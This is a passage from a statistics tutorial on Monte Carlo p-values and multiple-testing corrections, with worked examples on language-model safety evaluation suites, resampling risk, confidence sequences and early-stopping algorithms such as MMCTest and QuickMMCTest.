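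The same argument shows what goes wrong with S/B. Without ties, S is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to B, so under the null hypothesis

P(S/B ≤ c) = (⌊cB⌋ + 1)/(B + 1),

where ⌊cB⌋ is cB rounded down. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, derive this formula by averaging the binomial distribution of S over an ideal p-value spread evenly between 0 and 1. For one test at the 5% level with 200 draws, the false-alarm rate is 5.5%, which hardly matters. At Bonferroni's threshold of 0.00025 it is 1/201, about twenty times too high, because S is zero that often by luck alone.

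The table shows the resulting FWER for 200 independent tests of true null hypotheses without ties, using Bonferroni or Holm at the 5% level.

| Draws per test | FWER with S/B | FWER with (1 + S)/(1 + B) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 63% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 0% |
| 4,000 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 100,000 | 5.1% | 4.9% |

In a larger example from genetics, Phipson and Smyth consider 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would have an estimated p-value of exactly zero. These genes would stay significant after any multiple-testing correction, because zero is below every threshold.

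Some papers still use the plain fraction. It does no harm in *A Model of Diverse Sampling*, because 100,000 draws keep the two formulas within 0.00001 of each other. Ajayi and colleagues used it with 200 permutations per ladder. If a model's choices had not depended on any of the 100 ladders, and the tests were independent, BH would have had about a 39% chance of making at least one false discovery. In practice, BH's cut-off was near 0.05, where the choice of formula makes little difference.

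### A valid p-value can be inaccurate

Validity concerns repeated data sets, so a p-value can be valid even when it is a poor estimate of the ideal one. With 19 draws, the smallest possible Monte Carlo p-value is 1/20, so a test at the 5% level rejects only if there are no exceedances. This test is valid, but in the example, where the ideal p-value is 0.0303, it rejects with probability 0.9697^19, or 56%. Two analysts who ran it on the same grades would reach opposite conclusions about half the time.

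With 999 draws, each of them would reject more than 99.9% of the time. Gandy and Hahn aim for the decisions that ideal p-values would give, mainly because people who apply the same method to the same data should reach the same result. More draws improve this repeatability and add some power, but they do not make the test more valid.

### The minimum number of draws

A Monte Carlo p-value can never be smaller than 1/(1 + B). If only one category has got worse, its p-value must be at or below α/m for Bonferroni, Holm or BH to reject it, where m is the number of tests. Fischer, Barry and Ramdas (2024), in *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte-Carlo p-values*, give the resulting minimum:

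B ≥ m/α − 1.

For 200 categories and α = 0.05, this is 3,999 draws per test, or 799,800 in total. Doubling the number of categories roughly quadruples the total, because both the number of tests and the draws per test grow with m.

BH needs fewer draws when it rejects more hypotheses. With 20 rejections the threshold is 0.005, which 199 draws can reach. But an analyst who chooses B in advance doesn't know how many regressions there will be. If Ajayi and colleagues had added one to their counts of exceedances and draws, their smallest possible p-value would have risen to 1/201, ten times BH's first threshold. BH would then have rejected the null for at least ten ladders or for none.

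The minimum of 3,999 draws is also too small for reliable results, because a lone rejection then requires zero exceedances. A category with an ideal p-value of 0.0001, well below the threshold of 0.00025, would meet that requirement only 67% of the time. With 39,999 draws, the category can have up to nine exceedances and still be rejected, and the probability of rejection rises to about 99%.

A simulated p-value at its minimum can look more informative than it is. Chandrahas (2026) used *evalci*, a software library for comparing language models, to reanalyse the accuracy of nine models on MMLU, a knowledge benchmark, with a Holm correction for all 36 pairs. Five of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were significant, and all five had an adjusted p-value of 0.0036, although the gaps ranged from 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points. That p-value is 36 times 1/10,000, the smallest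 p-value that 9,999 draws can give, so it probably reflects the number of draws rather than the strength of the evidence.

More draws cannot help if the models differ on too few prompts. If a category has ten nonzero differences and all ten count against the new model, its ideal p-value is still 1/1024, about four times Bonferroni's threshold. The models must differ on at least 12 prompts in a category before it can be the only one rejected.

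### Flipping recorded grades or rerunning the model

Sign flips take little compute because they reuse grades the developer already has. At the minimum of 3,999 draws, the whole suite needs about 40 million coin tosses, which a laptop can do in seconds.

An analyst can also simulate the null hypothesis by rerunning a model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) checked whether companies that host open models serve the original versions, and found that 11 of 31 services did not match. In their main experiments, they sampled two sets of answers from the original model, measured the distance between the sets, and repeated this 1,000 times to see how large the distance gets when both come from the same model. As an alternative, they shuffled the recorded answers between the two sets, which needs no new answers but may reduce power. Shuffling gave the same overall trends.

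Reruns would be very expensive for the example suite. The analyst could keep the predecessor's recorded answers and rerun the predecessor in the new model's place, which takes 250 graded answers per category for each draw. With 3,999 draws and 200 categories, this requires about 200 million graded answers, 2,000 times as many as the suite itself. Even at a tenth of a cent each, they would cost $200,000. Resampling both sides, as Gao and colleagues did, would double the bill. They kept their own costs down by drawing repeatedly from a stored collection of answers, with 15,000 per prompt for the original models. A later section covers the separate problem of whether reruns, stored or fresh, count as independent draws.

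Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe a method that needs fewer reruns in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. For each prompt, they take one answer from the audited service and rank it among many answers from the reference model. If the models are the same, the ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1. One standard test then checks the ranks from all prompts for this even spread. With 100 reference answers per prompt, the suite's 10,000 prompts would need a million reruns instead of 200 million.

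Zhu and colleagues rank answers by how predictable their wording is to the reference model, so their test can detect a harmless change of style as well as a dangerous change. Ranking by safety instead would work poorly, because a safe/unsafe grade has only two values and random tie-breaking would determine most of the ranking. For a suite of pass/fail grades, flipping the recorded grades is better.

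### When simulation is unnecessary

Some sign-flip tests have an exact p-value that is easy to compute. If each model gives one yes/no result per prompt, the p-value depends only on the prompts where the results differ, and it is a coin-toss probability like the one in the first section. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports McNemar tests with a Holm correction over 40 comparisons. In one of them, Claude Fable 5.1 rejected 15 of 20 flawed items with the original prompt and 18 with a changed prompt. Four items went from accepted to rejected and one went from rejected to accepted, which gives a two-sided p-value of 12/32, or 0.38.

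Enumeration works when there are few signs to flip. *evalci* enumerates all patterns for up to 12 items. *FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that configure software environments, flips the signs of 14 families of tasks, which allows 16,384 patterns. The original plan was to sample 20,000 at random, which is more work than checking every one. For a comparison of two Gemini models, the exact calculation found 24 patterns at least as extreme as the observed result, so p = 24/16,384 ≈ 0.0015.

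For larger data sets with whole-number scores, *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics* (Zmigrod, Vieira and Cotterell, 2022) computes the exact distribution by convolution. The method starts with a total of zero and adds one prompt at a time. At each step, half of each total's probability moves to that total plus the prompt's difference, and half moves to that total minus the difference. Many sign patterns lead to the same total, so the number of totals stays small even though the number of patterns doubles with each differing prompt. Zmigrod and colleagues used a faster version of the method to test 10,000 sentences in about a tenth of a second, ten times faster than with 20,000 random draws.

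Convolution can also compute the ideal p-value exactly for the basic test in the example suite. The difference in the number of unsafe answers across a category is a whole number between −250 and 250, so convolution needs at most about 50,000 additions per category, a quarter of the number of coin tosses in 3,999 draws. It also removes the simulation error and the minimum p-value of 1/(1 + B). An analyst who compares only mean unsafe rates should therefore use it.

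Simulation is still necessary for statistics that don't reduce to sums of whole numbers, such as a median of finely graded harm scores. It is also necessary for Gao and colleagues' distances between texts and for Ajayi and colleagues' test, which refits a regression for every permutation.

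## When simulated p-values give the same rejections as ideal ones

When a suite has to simulate its p-values, a small error in one of them can change the decisions on several hypotheses. In the earlier example with ten categories, BH rejects six hypotheses if the sixth-smallest p-value has its ideal value of 0.0295, just below the threshold of 0.030, but only two if a simulation estimates it at 0.031.

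Errors of this size are normal, because with 1,000 draws the standard error of the estimate is about 0.005, ten times the gap between 0.0295 and 0.030. With 999 draws, BH rejects all six hypotheses only if the sixth test has at most 29 exceedances, which happens about 51% of the time even if the other nine p-values are exact. The gap reaches three standard errors only at about a million draws.

### How many decisions are unstable

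Gandy (2009), in *Sequential Implementation of Monte Carlo Tests with Uniformly Bounded Resampling Risk*, defines the resampling risk as the probability that the simulated and the ideal p-value fall on different sides of the threshold. For an ideal p-value of 0.11, a threshold of 0.10 and 999 draws, the risk is 14.6%.

No fixed number of draws brings the worst-case risk of differing from the ideal decision below 50%. Suppose the ideal p-value equals the threshold, and the estimate is at or below the threshold with probability q. Rejecting is correct, so the risk is 1 − q. If the ideal p-value were very slightly higher, rejecting would be wrong but q would hardly change, so the risk would be about q. Either q or 1 − q is at least 50%, so the risk is about 50% or more in at least one of these cases.

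A large family of tests usually has some p-values close to the threshold. Gandy and Hahn reanalysed a dataset of 3,465 gene regions, testing whether a chemical modification clusters towards the start of each region. An earlier analysis had rejected 2,747 of the hypotheses. Gandy and Hahn reran the simulation 1,000 times on the same data and called a decision unstable if its less common outcome occurred in more than 1% of the runs.

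| Draws per test | Unstable decisions |
|---|---|
| 100 | 349 |
| 1,000 | 107 |
| 10,000 | 33 |

Each tenfold increase in draws divides the number of unstable decisions by a little over three, roughly the square root of ten. This is expected because the unstable p-values lie in a band around the threshold whose width is proportional to the standard error. At this rate, a million draws per test would still leave about three unstable decisions.

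Gandy and Hahn found a similar pattern in a study of 9,335 yeast genes. They used a stricter definition, counting a decision as unstable only if the less common outcome occurred in more than 10% of runs. They found 680 unstable decisions with 100 draws, 230 with 1,000 and 65 with 10,000. Even with 10,000 draws, an average of 21 decisions per run differed from those based on reference p-values, which they computed from a million permutations per gene.

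An unstable list of rejections can still have a controlled error rate. Monte Carlo p-values of the form (1 + S)/(1 + B) are valid, so with independent tests BH keeps the FDR at or below α even with 100 draws. This is a validity guarantee, which limits the FWER or FDR of the reported rejections. An agreement guarantee limits the probability that the reported decisions differ from those the ideal p-values would give. *Detection of mean changes in partially observed functional data* (2025) uses a permutation test with a bounded resampling risk, and likewise notes that this bound is unrelated to the test's type I and type II errors.

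The validity guarantee depends on the simulation errors being random. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg* (Chen, Szechtman and Seri, 2025) shows that someone who deliberately alters a few test scores, or sometimes just one, can push the FDR well above its limit. Simulation noise isn't chosen to have this effect, but a developer who reruns an unstable simulation until an unwelcome flag disappears is choosing among the errors, so the guarantee no longer applies.

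### An interval for each ideal p-value

To guarantee the same rejections as the ideal p-values, Gandy and Hahn replace each estimated p-value with an interval. An ordinary confidence interval is reliable only if the number of draws is fixed in advance. If an analyst recomputes it after every batch, at least one of the intervals is more likely to miss the true value. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each number of draws, that with a stated probability all contain the true value.

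Ding, Gandy and Hahn (2016), in *A simple method for implementing Monte Carlo tests*, use a confidence sequence that Robbins and Lai developed in the 1970s. After n draws with S exceedances, the interval contains every p for which

(n + 1) × C(n, S) × p^S × (1 − p)^(n − S) > β,

where C(n, S) is the number of ways to choose S of the n draws. If S is between 1 and n − 1, the limits are the two values of p that make the sides equal. If S = 0, the interval runs from 0 to 1 − (β/(n + 1))^(1/n), and if S = n it is the mirror image. With probability at least 1 − β, the ideal p-value is inside every interval in the series.

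The proof compares two probabilities of seeing S exceedances in n draws. If p is the ideal p-value, the probability is binomial, C(n, S) × p^S × (1 − p)^(n − S). If we instead choose p uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the probability is 1/(n + 1) for every S from 0 to n. Let M be the second probability divided by the first. When p is the ideal p-value, M starts at 1, is never negative, and its expected value after the next draw is its current value. By Ville's inequality, the probability that M ever reaches 1/β is therefore at most β. The interval excludes p exactly when M is at least 1/β, so the probability that it ever excludes the ideal p-value is at most β.

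The category from the previous section had 30 exceedances in 999 draws and an ideal p-value of 0.0303. If the suite allows a total error of ε = 0.01 across its 200 tests, each test gets β = 0.01/200 = 0.00005. Solving the equation numerically gives an interval from 0.0095 to 0.0680. An ordinary 95% interval would run from about 0.02 to 0.04. The first interval is wider because it has to hold across all 200 tests and at every possible stopping point.

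An interval this wide can still be enough to decide whether BH rejects a category. BH's threshold is 0.00025 times the number of rejections, so BH could reject this category only if it rejected at least 39 in total. If the results of the other tests rule out that many rejections, 999 draws are enough to show that BH would not reject this category.

Rejections near Bonferroni's threshold need far more draws. A category with no exceedances needs about 85,000 draws before the upper limit on its p-value falls to 0.00025, although 3,999 draws are enough to make a rejection possible.

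### Rejected, not rejected and undecided

The full procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose the total error ε and give each of the m tests a confidence sequence with β = ε/m.
2. After each batch of draws, update the intervals. If an earlier interval had a tighter limit, keep that limit.
3. Apply the correction to the upper limits, as if they were the p-values. Call the resulting rejections the inner list.
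4. Apply the correction to the lower limits. Call these rejections the outer list.
5. Report the inner list as rejected, everything outside the outer list as not rejected, and the rest as undecided.

The table applies this to the ten categories with ε = 0.01 and 10,000 draws per test. For simplicity, it assumes that the share of exceedances equals the ideal p-value in each test and that no earlier limit was tighter.

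| Rank | Share of exceedances | Lower limit | Upper limit | BH threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0037 | 0.005 | rejected |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.0010 | 0.0068 | 0.010 | rejected |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.0105 | 0.0232 | 0.015 | undecided |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.0154 | 0.0302 | 0.020 | undecided |
| 5 | 0.027 | 0.0197 | 0.0359 | 0.025 | undecided |
| 6 | 0.0295 | 0.0218 | 0.0387 | 0.030 | undecided |
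| 7 | 0.060 | 0.0491 | 0.0724 | 0.035 | not rejected |

The other three categories have lower limits above 0.19, so BH does not reject them either. BH rejects two hypotheses using the upper limits and six using the lower limits, which leaves four undecided. These four depend on the sixth p-value and will be settled together. If the shares of exceedances stay the same, settling them takes about 3.5 million draws for the sixth test.

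Holm's rejections are much easier to determine for these data. Holm's inner list contains the first hypothesis and its outer list contains the first two, so only the second is undecided. About 20,000 draws would settle it.

### Why the ideal list lies between the two

Suppose every interval contains its ideal p-value. The upper limits are then at least as large as the ideal p-values, and the lower limits are at most as large. With a monotonic correction, lowering p-values never removes a rejection. Going from the upper limits to the ideal p-values can therefore only add rejections, and so can going from the ideal p-values to the lower limits:

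inner list ⊆ ideal list ⊆ outer list.

Step 2 never widens an interval, so the inner list can only grow and the outer list can only shrink. The procedure therefore never reverses a decision.

Each confidence sequence fails at some point with probability at most ε/m. By Boole's inequality, the probability that any of the m sequences ever fails is at most m × ε/m = ε. So with probability at least 1 − ε, every hypothesis reported as rejected or not rejected gets the same decision as it would with the ideal p-values, no matter when the analyst stops.

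Boole's inequality doesn't require the tests to be independent, so the agreement guarantee holds even if two categories have similar prompts or the analyst uses the same coin tosses for all 200 tests. But within each test, given the recorded data, the draws must be independent, and each draw's probability of being an exceedance must equal the ideal p-value.

With ε = 0.01, Gandy and Hahn obtained the following averages for the gene data.

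| Draws per test | Rejected | Not rejected | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 161.8 | 3,303.2 |
| 1,000 | 2,386.0 | 487.5 | 591.5 |
| 10,000 | 2,649.0 | 624.6 | 191.4 |

None of the procedure's decisions was unstable in 1,000 repetitions, but the procedure is cautious. With 10,000 draws it leaves 191 regions undecided, while ordinary estimates gave only 33 unstable decisions. However, a reader who sees only the usual list of rejections can't tell which 33 are unstable. With 100 draws the procedure rejects nothing, so it is suited to evaluations that can run thousands of draws per test.

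### When the lists reach the ideal one

The agreement guarantee would hold even if most hypotheses stayed undecided forever, so Gandy and Hahn prove that the inner and outer lists both equal the ideal list after some finite number of draws. This convergence theorem has four conditions when α is fixed.

1. Every interval always contains its ideal p-value.
2. The intervals of the undecided tests shrink towards length zero.
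3. The correction is monotonic, and its result stays the same if we lower the p-values of rejected hypotheses or raise those of the others.
4. There is a distance δ > 0 such that any set of p-values within δ of the ideal ones gives the same rejections.

The first condition holds with probability at least 1 − ε. For the second, Gandy, Hahn and Ding (2017) prove in *Implementing Monte Carlo Tests with P-value Buckets* that the Robbins-Lai interval is never longer than √(2 ln((n + 1)/β)/n). With β = 0.00005, this bound is about 0.007 after a million draws, and the interval is much shorter than the bound when the p-value is small.

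The third condition includes more than monotonicity because an efficient simulation stops drawing samples for tests already decided, which leaves their intervals wide. To see why these wide intervals do no harm, we can start with the lower limits, which give the outer list, and replace them with the ideal p-values in two steps.

We first replace the lower limits of the hypotheses outside the outer list. This raises the p-values of hypotheses that the correction doesn't reject, so the result stays the same. We then replace the lower limits of the hypotheses on the inner list. The correction still rejects these hypotheses because their new values are no higher than their upper limits. Restoring the lower limits would only lower the p-values of rejected hypotheses, so this step doesn't change the result either.

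Only the undecided tests still use their lower limits. Once their intervals are short enough, all the values taken together are within δ of the ideal p-values, so the outer list equals the ideal list by the fourth condition. The same argument with upper limits shows that the inner list also equals the ideal list.

### Which corrections qualify

A step-up or step-down procedure meets the third condition if its thresholds never fall as the rank rises, so Bonferroni, Holm, Hochberg and BH all qualify.

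We proved in the section on corrections that these procedures are monotonic, so we only need to check the rest of the condition. Suppose a step-up procedure rejects k hypotheses. If we lower some of their p-values, rank k still meets its threshold and the later ranks do not change. If we raise the p-values of the other hypotheses, the later ranks still miss their thresholds. A step-down procedure that rejects k hypotheses has passed ranks 1 to k and failed at rank k + 1. Lowering the first k p-values keeps them below their thresholds, and raising the others keeps rank k + 1 above its own.

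Hahn (2016), in *Arithmetics with multiple testing procedures*, shows that rising or constant thresholds are also necessary, and that combining two suitable corrections can produce an unsuitable one. Suppose an analyst sets α = 0.1 and rejects a hypothesis only if both BH and Šidák's step-down correction reject it. Šidák's thresholds are equal to Holm's or slightly higher. With the p-values 0.034, 0.06 and 1, BH rejects the first two hypotheses and Šidák's correction rejects only the first, so the combination rejects the first. If the second p-value rises to 1, BH rejects nothing, so the combination also rejects nothing, even though the only p-value that changed belonged to a hypothesis it had not rejected.

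Hommel's procedure, which is more powerful than Hochberg's, does not qualify. It finds the largest k for which the k largest p-values, in increasing order, exceed α/k, 2α/k, ..., α respectively. It then rejects every hypothesis with a p-value of at most α/k. If there is no such k, it rejects all the hypotheses.

Gandy and Hahn give a counterexample with three tests, in which Hommel's procedure loses a rejection when we raise the p-value of a hypothesis it had not rejected. With α = 0.05, take the p-values 0.0187, 0.027 and 1. For k = 2, the two largest exceed their thresholds of 0.025 and 0.05. For k = 3, the second p-value does not exceed its threshold of 0.0333. The procedure therefore uses k = 2 and rejects only the first hypothesis. If we raise the second p-value to 0.035, k = 3 works, the cut-off falls to 0.0167, and the procedure rejects nothing.

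In a simulation, this could leave the first test undecided forever. Suppose the interval for the second p-value runs from 0.026 to 0.04. Hommel's procedure does not reject the second hypothesis at either limit, so an efficient simulation would stop drawing for it. But the procedure rejects the first hypothesis at the lower limit and not at the upper one, however precisely we know the first p-value.

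However, Hommel's procedure is monotonic, so the ideal list still lies between the inner and outer lists. An analyst can use it safely by continuing to take draws for every test, because every interval then shrinks and the third condition requires only monotonicity.

### Ties and near ties

The fourth condition fails if an ideal p-value exactly equals the threshold that decides the result. Suppose the 125th-smallest ideal p-value in the suite of 200 categories is 32/1024, or 0.03125. BH's threshold at rank 125 is 125 × 0.05/200, which is also 0.03125. BH rejects when the two are equal, so an exact calculation would reject 125 hypotheses, provided no later rank meets its threshold.

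Simulation cannot settle the case where the ideal p-value equals the threshold, here 0.03125. As long as the confidence interval contains that value, its upper limit is above the threshold. Ding and colleagues point out that the confidence sequence ever excludes the value with probability at most β. If it never does, the undecided hypotheses stay undecided however many simulations are run.

Gandy and Hahn show that ties have probability zero if the p-values have a continuous distribution, but note that this need not hold for discrete ones. Sign-flip p-values are discrete, since each is a whole number divided by a power of two. BH's thresholds for the suite are k/4000, and 4000 = 32 × 125, so a threshold can equal a sign-flip p-value only at multiples of 1/32. The only such multiple up to 0.05 is 1/32 itself, the value in the example, which is the threshold for k = 125. A search for regressions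 will rarely reject 125 of 200 hypotheses, so this tie is unlikely to matter.

With Holm, Hochberg or Bonferroni at α = 0.05, a sign-flip p-value cannot equal a rejection threshold. Sign-flip p-values are whole numbers divided by powers of two, and every threshold has the form 1/(20j) for a whole number j. The two could be equal only if 20j divided a power of two, which is impossible because 20j is divisible by 5.

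Other tests can have more ties. A test that shuffles seven items has p-values that are multiples of 1/5040, so with 100 such tests, BH at 5% can have ties at ranks 25, 50, 75 and 100.

Near ties are more common, and they take many draws to resolve, because the number of draws grows roughly with one over the square of the gap between the p-value and the threshold. In an example from Muir's *Efficient and safe Monte Carlo testing with multiple-comparisons correction*, a MATLAB version of Gandy and Hahn's method took 2,872,983 draws for each of two tests to separate a p-value of 0.06 from a threshold of 0.061.

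Hahn (2018), in *On the expected runtime of multiple testing algorithms with bounded error*, proves that the expected runtime can be infinite. Deciding which side of a threshold a p-value falls on takes about 1/x² draws, where x is the distance between them. If p-values are spread continuously around the threshold, the average of 1/x² is infinite. With Bonferroni, all but two of the tests still have a finite expected runtime. With a step-up or step-down procedure, one p-value near its threshold can delay the decisions on all the others, so no method with bounded error can guarantee even one decision in finite expected time.

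This result is less discouraging than it sounds. When Hahn simulated BH with 10 to 10,000 hypotheses and assumed that two p-values remained unresolved, often only a handful of decisions were still open. Sign-flip p-values also take only finitely many values for a given number of prompts and answers, so apart from exact ties there is a smallest possible gap.

The best way to deal with ties is to compute the p-value exactly where possible. For mean unsafe rates, the analyst can do this with the convolution method from the previous section. The analyst can also choose a slightly different α before seeing the data. With α = 0.049, the threshold at rank 125 becomes 0.030625, and about 2.8 million draws would show that a p-value of 0.03125 is above it.

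The third way is to accept an intermediate answer. Gandy and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into "buckets" and stop sampling when the confidence interval for the p-value fits inside one of them. They prove that a method with a bounded resampling risk can have a finite expected runtime for every p-value only if the buckets overlap. For a 5% threshold, for example, they add a bucket from 4.5% to 5.5%. In a safety suite, it makes little practical difference whether a p-value is 0.0312 or 0.0313, so when telling them apart would take millions more draws, it is better to report the category as undecided.

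### Error rates of an unfinished list

Most analysts will stop while some hypotheses are undecided and will want to know the error rate of what they report. If the correction limits the FWER to α, the inner list has an FWER of at most α + ε, because it contains a false rejection only if the ideal list does or a confidence sequence has failed.

The FDR is harder to bound, because removing correct rejections from a list increases the proportion of the remaining rejections that are false. Gandy and Hahn give two stopping rules, each with its own bound. Let r_in and r_out be the lengths of the inner and outer lists.

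- If the analyst stops once r_out/r_in ≤ η, for a number η ≥ 1 chosen in advance, the FDR of the inner list is at most ηα.
- If the analyst stops once (r_out − r_in)/r_out ≤ ξ, for a number ξ ≥ 0 chosen in advance, the FDR of the outer list is at most α + ξ.

To derive them, let R be the number of rejections on the ideal list and V the number of these that are false. The inner list has at most V false rejections, and R is at most r_out. The false share of the inner list is therefore at most

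V/r_in = (V/R) × (R/r_in) ≤ (V/R) × (r_out/r_in) ≤ η × V/R.

The average of V/R is the FDR of the ideal list, which is at most α. The outer list has at most V + (r_out − r_in) false rejections and is at least as long as the ideal list, so its proportion of false rejections is at most V/R + ξ.

Both derivations assume that the ideal list lies between the other two, but this is guaranteed only with probability 1 − ε. If a confidence sequence fails, the false share could be as high as 1. The correct general bounds are therefore ηα + ε and α + ξ + ε. Gandy and Hahn's statement of the result leaves out the ε.

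The extra term is needed. Take a single test of a true null hypothesis whose ideal p-value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Suppose its confidence sequence fails with probability ε, independently of the data, and always gives intervals close to zero when it fails. The test then rejects with probability α + ε(1 − α), which is more than α. The Robbins-Lai intervals are conservative and would give a lower rejection probability, but the theorem covers any confidence sequence with the stated error.

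Reducing ε adds relatively few draws. In the ten-category example, reducing it from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the number of draws needed to settle the sixth p-value from about 3.5 million to about 4.1 million. With ε = 0.001 and η = 1.1, running BH at 4.4% keeps the FDR of the inner list below 5%.

The rule for an empty inner list also needs a small change. Gandy and Hahn count r_out/r_in as zero when the inner list is empty. Taken literally, this stops the simulation at the start, before it can reject anything. Continuing until the inner list has at least one entry or the outer list has none fixes this, and the bound still holds.

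Fixing η before the simulation is also important. In the table for ten categories, the ratio after 10,000 draws is 6/2 = 3. An analyst who had chosen η = 3 could report the two rejections with an FDR bound of 3 × 5% + 1% = 16%. An analyst who had chosen η = 1.1 and had no budget for more draws would have to report no rejections to keep the bound for that η.

The list to act on depends on the purpose of the tests. In a search for regressions, where missing one is worse than a false alarm, it makes sense to investigate the undecided categories too. A developer certifying categories as safe should include only those on the inner list and treat the undecided ones as not yet shown to be safe.

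### When the threshold is estimated too

When many null hypotheses are false, BH is stricter than necessary, because its FDR under independence is at most α times the share of null hypotheses that are true. Some analysts estimate this share and divide α by it. The gene study used an estimate by Pounds and Cheng, which is twice the average p-value, capped at 1. The estimate relies on p-values averaging about one half for true null hypotheses and less for false ones.

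If the p-values are simulated, this adjusted α is uncertain too, so Gandy and Hahn give it an interval as well. They combine the interval's lowest value with the upper limits of the p-values to get the inner list, and its highest value with the lower limits to get the outer list. The FDR bounds for unfinished lists then apply only if BH with the estimated threshold limits the FDR.

The simplest way to get an interval for α is to calculate the estimate twice, once from the lower limits of all the p-value intervals and once from the upper limits. Gandy and Hahn call this the plug-in interval, and using it left 191 gene regions undecided, as reported above. It holds whenever the p-value intervals hold, so it adds no assumptions or error.

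They also tried a narrower interval based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent values between 0 and 1 can stray from its expected value. With n draws for each of m tests, the average p-value is within

√(ln(2/γ)/(2mn))

of the overall share of exceedances, with probability at least 1 − γ. This reduced the number of undecided regions after 10,000 draws from 191 to 106.

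Unlike Boole's inequality, this formula requires draws to be independent across tests as well as within them, because it treats all mn results as separate pieces of evidence. Gandy and Hahn simulate each test separately, so their draws meet this condition. Similar prompts in two categories would not make the draws dependent, since the recorded data are fixed and only the simulation is random.

The condition fails if an analyst saves computing time by using the same coin tosses for every category. The 200 results from one draw can then be correlated, and only the n draws are independent. For a single check after 10,000 draws, with γ = 0.01/201, the formula gives a margin of 0.0016 on either side. A version that treats each draw's average over the 200 tests as one observation remains valid when tests share their draws, but its margin is 0.023. The plug-in interval is the better choice in that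 case, because its margin is about 0.021 if the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

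## Stopping the simulation early

If the analyst fixes the number of draws in advance, each test in the suite of 200 categories needs at least 3,999 draws, but most tests have a clear result long before that. A category with an ideal p-value of 0.5 has about ten exceedances after 20 draws and will almost certainly never look like a regression. Stopping such tests early avoids most of the draws.

Some methods for stopping early guarantee agreement with the ideal decisions, while others guarantee only that the FWER or FDR is controlled. Guaranteeing only error control usually takes much less simulation, but it allows two analysts with the same data to report different lists of rejected hypotheses.

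### Drawing only for undecided tests

MMCTest, Gandy and Hahn's algorithm, keeps the inner and outer lists from the previous section and draws only for the undecided tests, which are on the outer list but not the inner one. In each round it adds a batch of draws to every undecided test and recomputes both lists. The batches start at about a dozen draws and grow by a quarter each round. The published version uses Clopper-Pearson intervals, which are exact for a fixed number of draws, and divides the total error ε among the tests and rounds. Half of ε goes to the first 10,000 draws of each test and the rest to later draws.

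The algorithm stops when the number of undecided tests falls to a target or the budget runs out. The agreement guarantee covers every decision made by then.

Gandy and Hahn ran it on the 9,335 yeast genes, with BH at 10% and ε = 0.01.

| Undecided tests | Total draws |
|---|---|
| 100 | 24.5 million |
| 50 | 49.7 million |
| 20 | 159 million |
| 10 | 255 million |
| 5 | 12 billion |

Every decision matched the one from the reference p-values. The first row took only about 2,600 draws per test, but reducing the number of undecided tests from ten to five took 98% of the 12 billion draws. This fits Hahn's proof that the expected time to settle every test can be infinite, and it's a good reason to set the target number of undecided tests above zero. An example in Gandy's *Safe Implementation of Monte Carlo Tests*, the manual for the R package *simctest*, stops at ten undecided tests out of 500.

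With a small budget, MMCTest can report few decisions that carry its guarantee. The next table compares MMCTest with a method that gives every gene the same number of draws. A decision is wrong if it differs from the one based on the reference p-values. A forced decision comes from applying BH to the estimates (1 + S)/(1 + B) when MMCTest stops.

| Average draws per test | Wrong, equal draws | Undecided, MMCTest | Wrong, MMCTest forced |
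|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 238 | 7,677 | 236 |
| 1,000 | 69 | 317 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 21 | 32 | 3 |

With forcing, the agreement guarantee no longer holds. The proof that the p-values are valid also fails, because the number of draws depends on the results. But with 1,000 or more draws per test, forcing makes far fewer errors than giving every test the same number of draws, because the extra draws go to the close cases.

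### Faster methods with weaker guarantees

MCFDR, introduced in *Sequential Monte Carlo multiple testing* (2011), stops drawing for a test after a set number of exceedances. The paper recommends 20. MCFDR ends the whole simulation once BH would reject all the remaining hypotheses at their current estimated p-values. Neither rule limits the chance of missing the ideal list, and *Adaptive Monte Carlo Multiple Testing via Multi-Armed Bandits* (Zhang, Zou and Tse, 2019) counts MCFDR among the heuristics with no formal FDR guarantee.

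MCFDR is still useful when draws are scarce. On the yeast data, it used 2.2 million draws, about 240 per gene, and made 123 wrong decisions. Gandy and Hahn found that MMCTest, with the same budget, left 7,268 genes undecided and made 130 wrong decisions when forced to decide on every gene. With 105 million draws, MMCTest did better, making three wrong decisions when forced, compared with 18 for MCFDR. On the gene regions from the previous section, Gandy and Hahn found that about 353 of MCFDR's decisions changed at random between runs. A simple simulation with 100 draws per test takes about as much computation and had 349 unstable decisions, so early stopping did not make the list more repeatable there.

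*QuickMMCTest* (Gandy and Hahn, 2014) allocates draws using Thompson sampling, a general method for dividing effort under uncertainty. The algorithm represents uncertainty about each ideal p-value with a Beta(1 + S, 1 + k − S) distribution, where S is the number of exceedances in k draws.

1. Pick a random p-value for each test from its distribution, apply the correction to the whole set, and repeat this 1,000 times.
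2. For each test, find the share of repetitions that reject it, and take that share or one minus it, whichever is smaller. A test with a rejection share of 50% gets the largest weight, and one with a share of 0% or 100% gets none.
3. Divide the next batch of draws in proportion to these weights.

After ten rounds, the method rejects each hypothesis that the correction rejected in more than half of the repetitions. In a simulation with 5,000 tests and an average of 1,000 draws each, BH made 2 wrong decisions with this method and 32 when every test got the same number of draws. With Holm and 10,000 draws, the numbers were 3.4 and 88. With equal draws, Holm rejected nothing because 10,000 draws can't give a p-value as low as its first threshold of 0.00002.

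QuickMMCTest does not guarantee that its decisions are correct. With the Holm procedure and 1,000 draws per test, it rejected on average 3.2 hypotheses that Holm would not reject using the ideal p-values. An analyst could keep its rule for allocating draws and still have the agreement guarantee by basing the decisions on Robbins-Lai intervals, which remain valid however the draws are divided among the tests.

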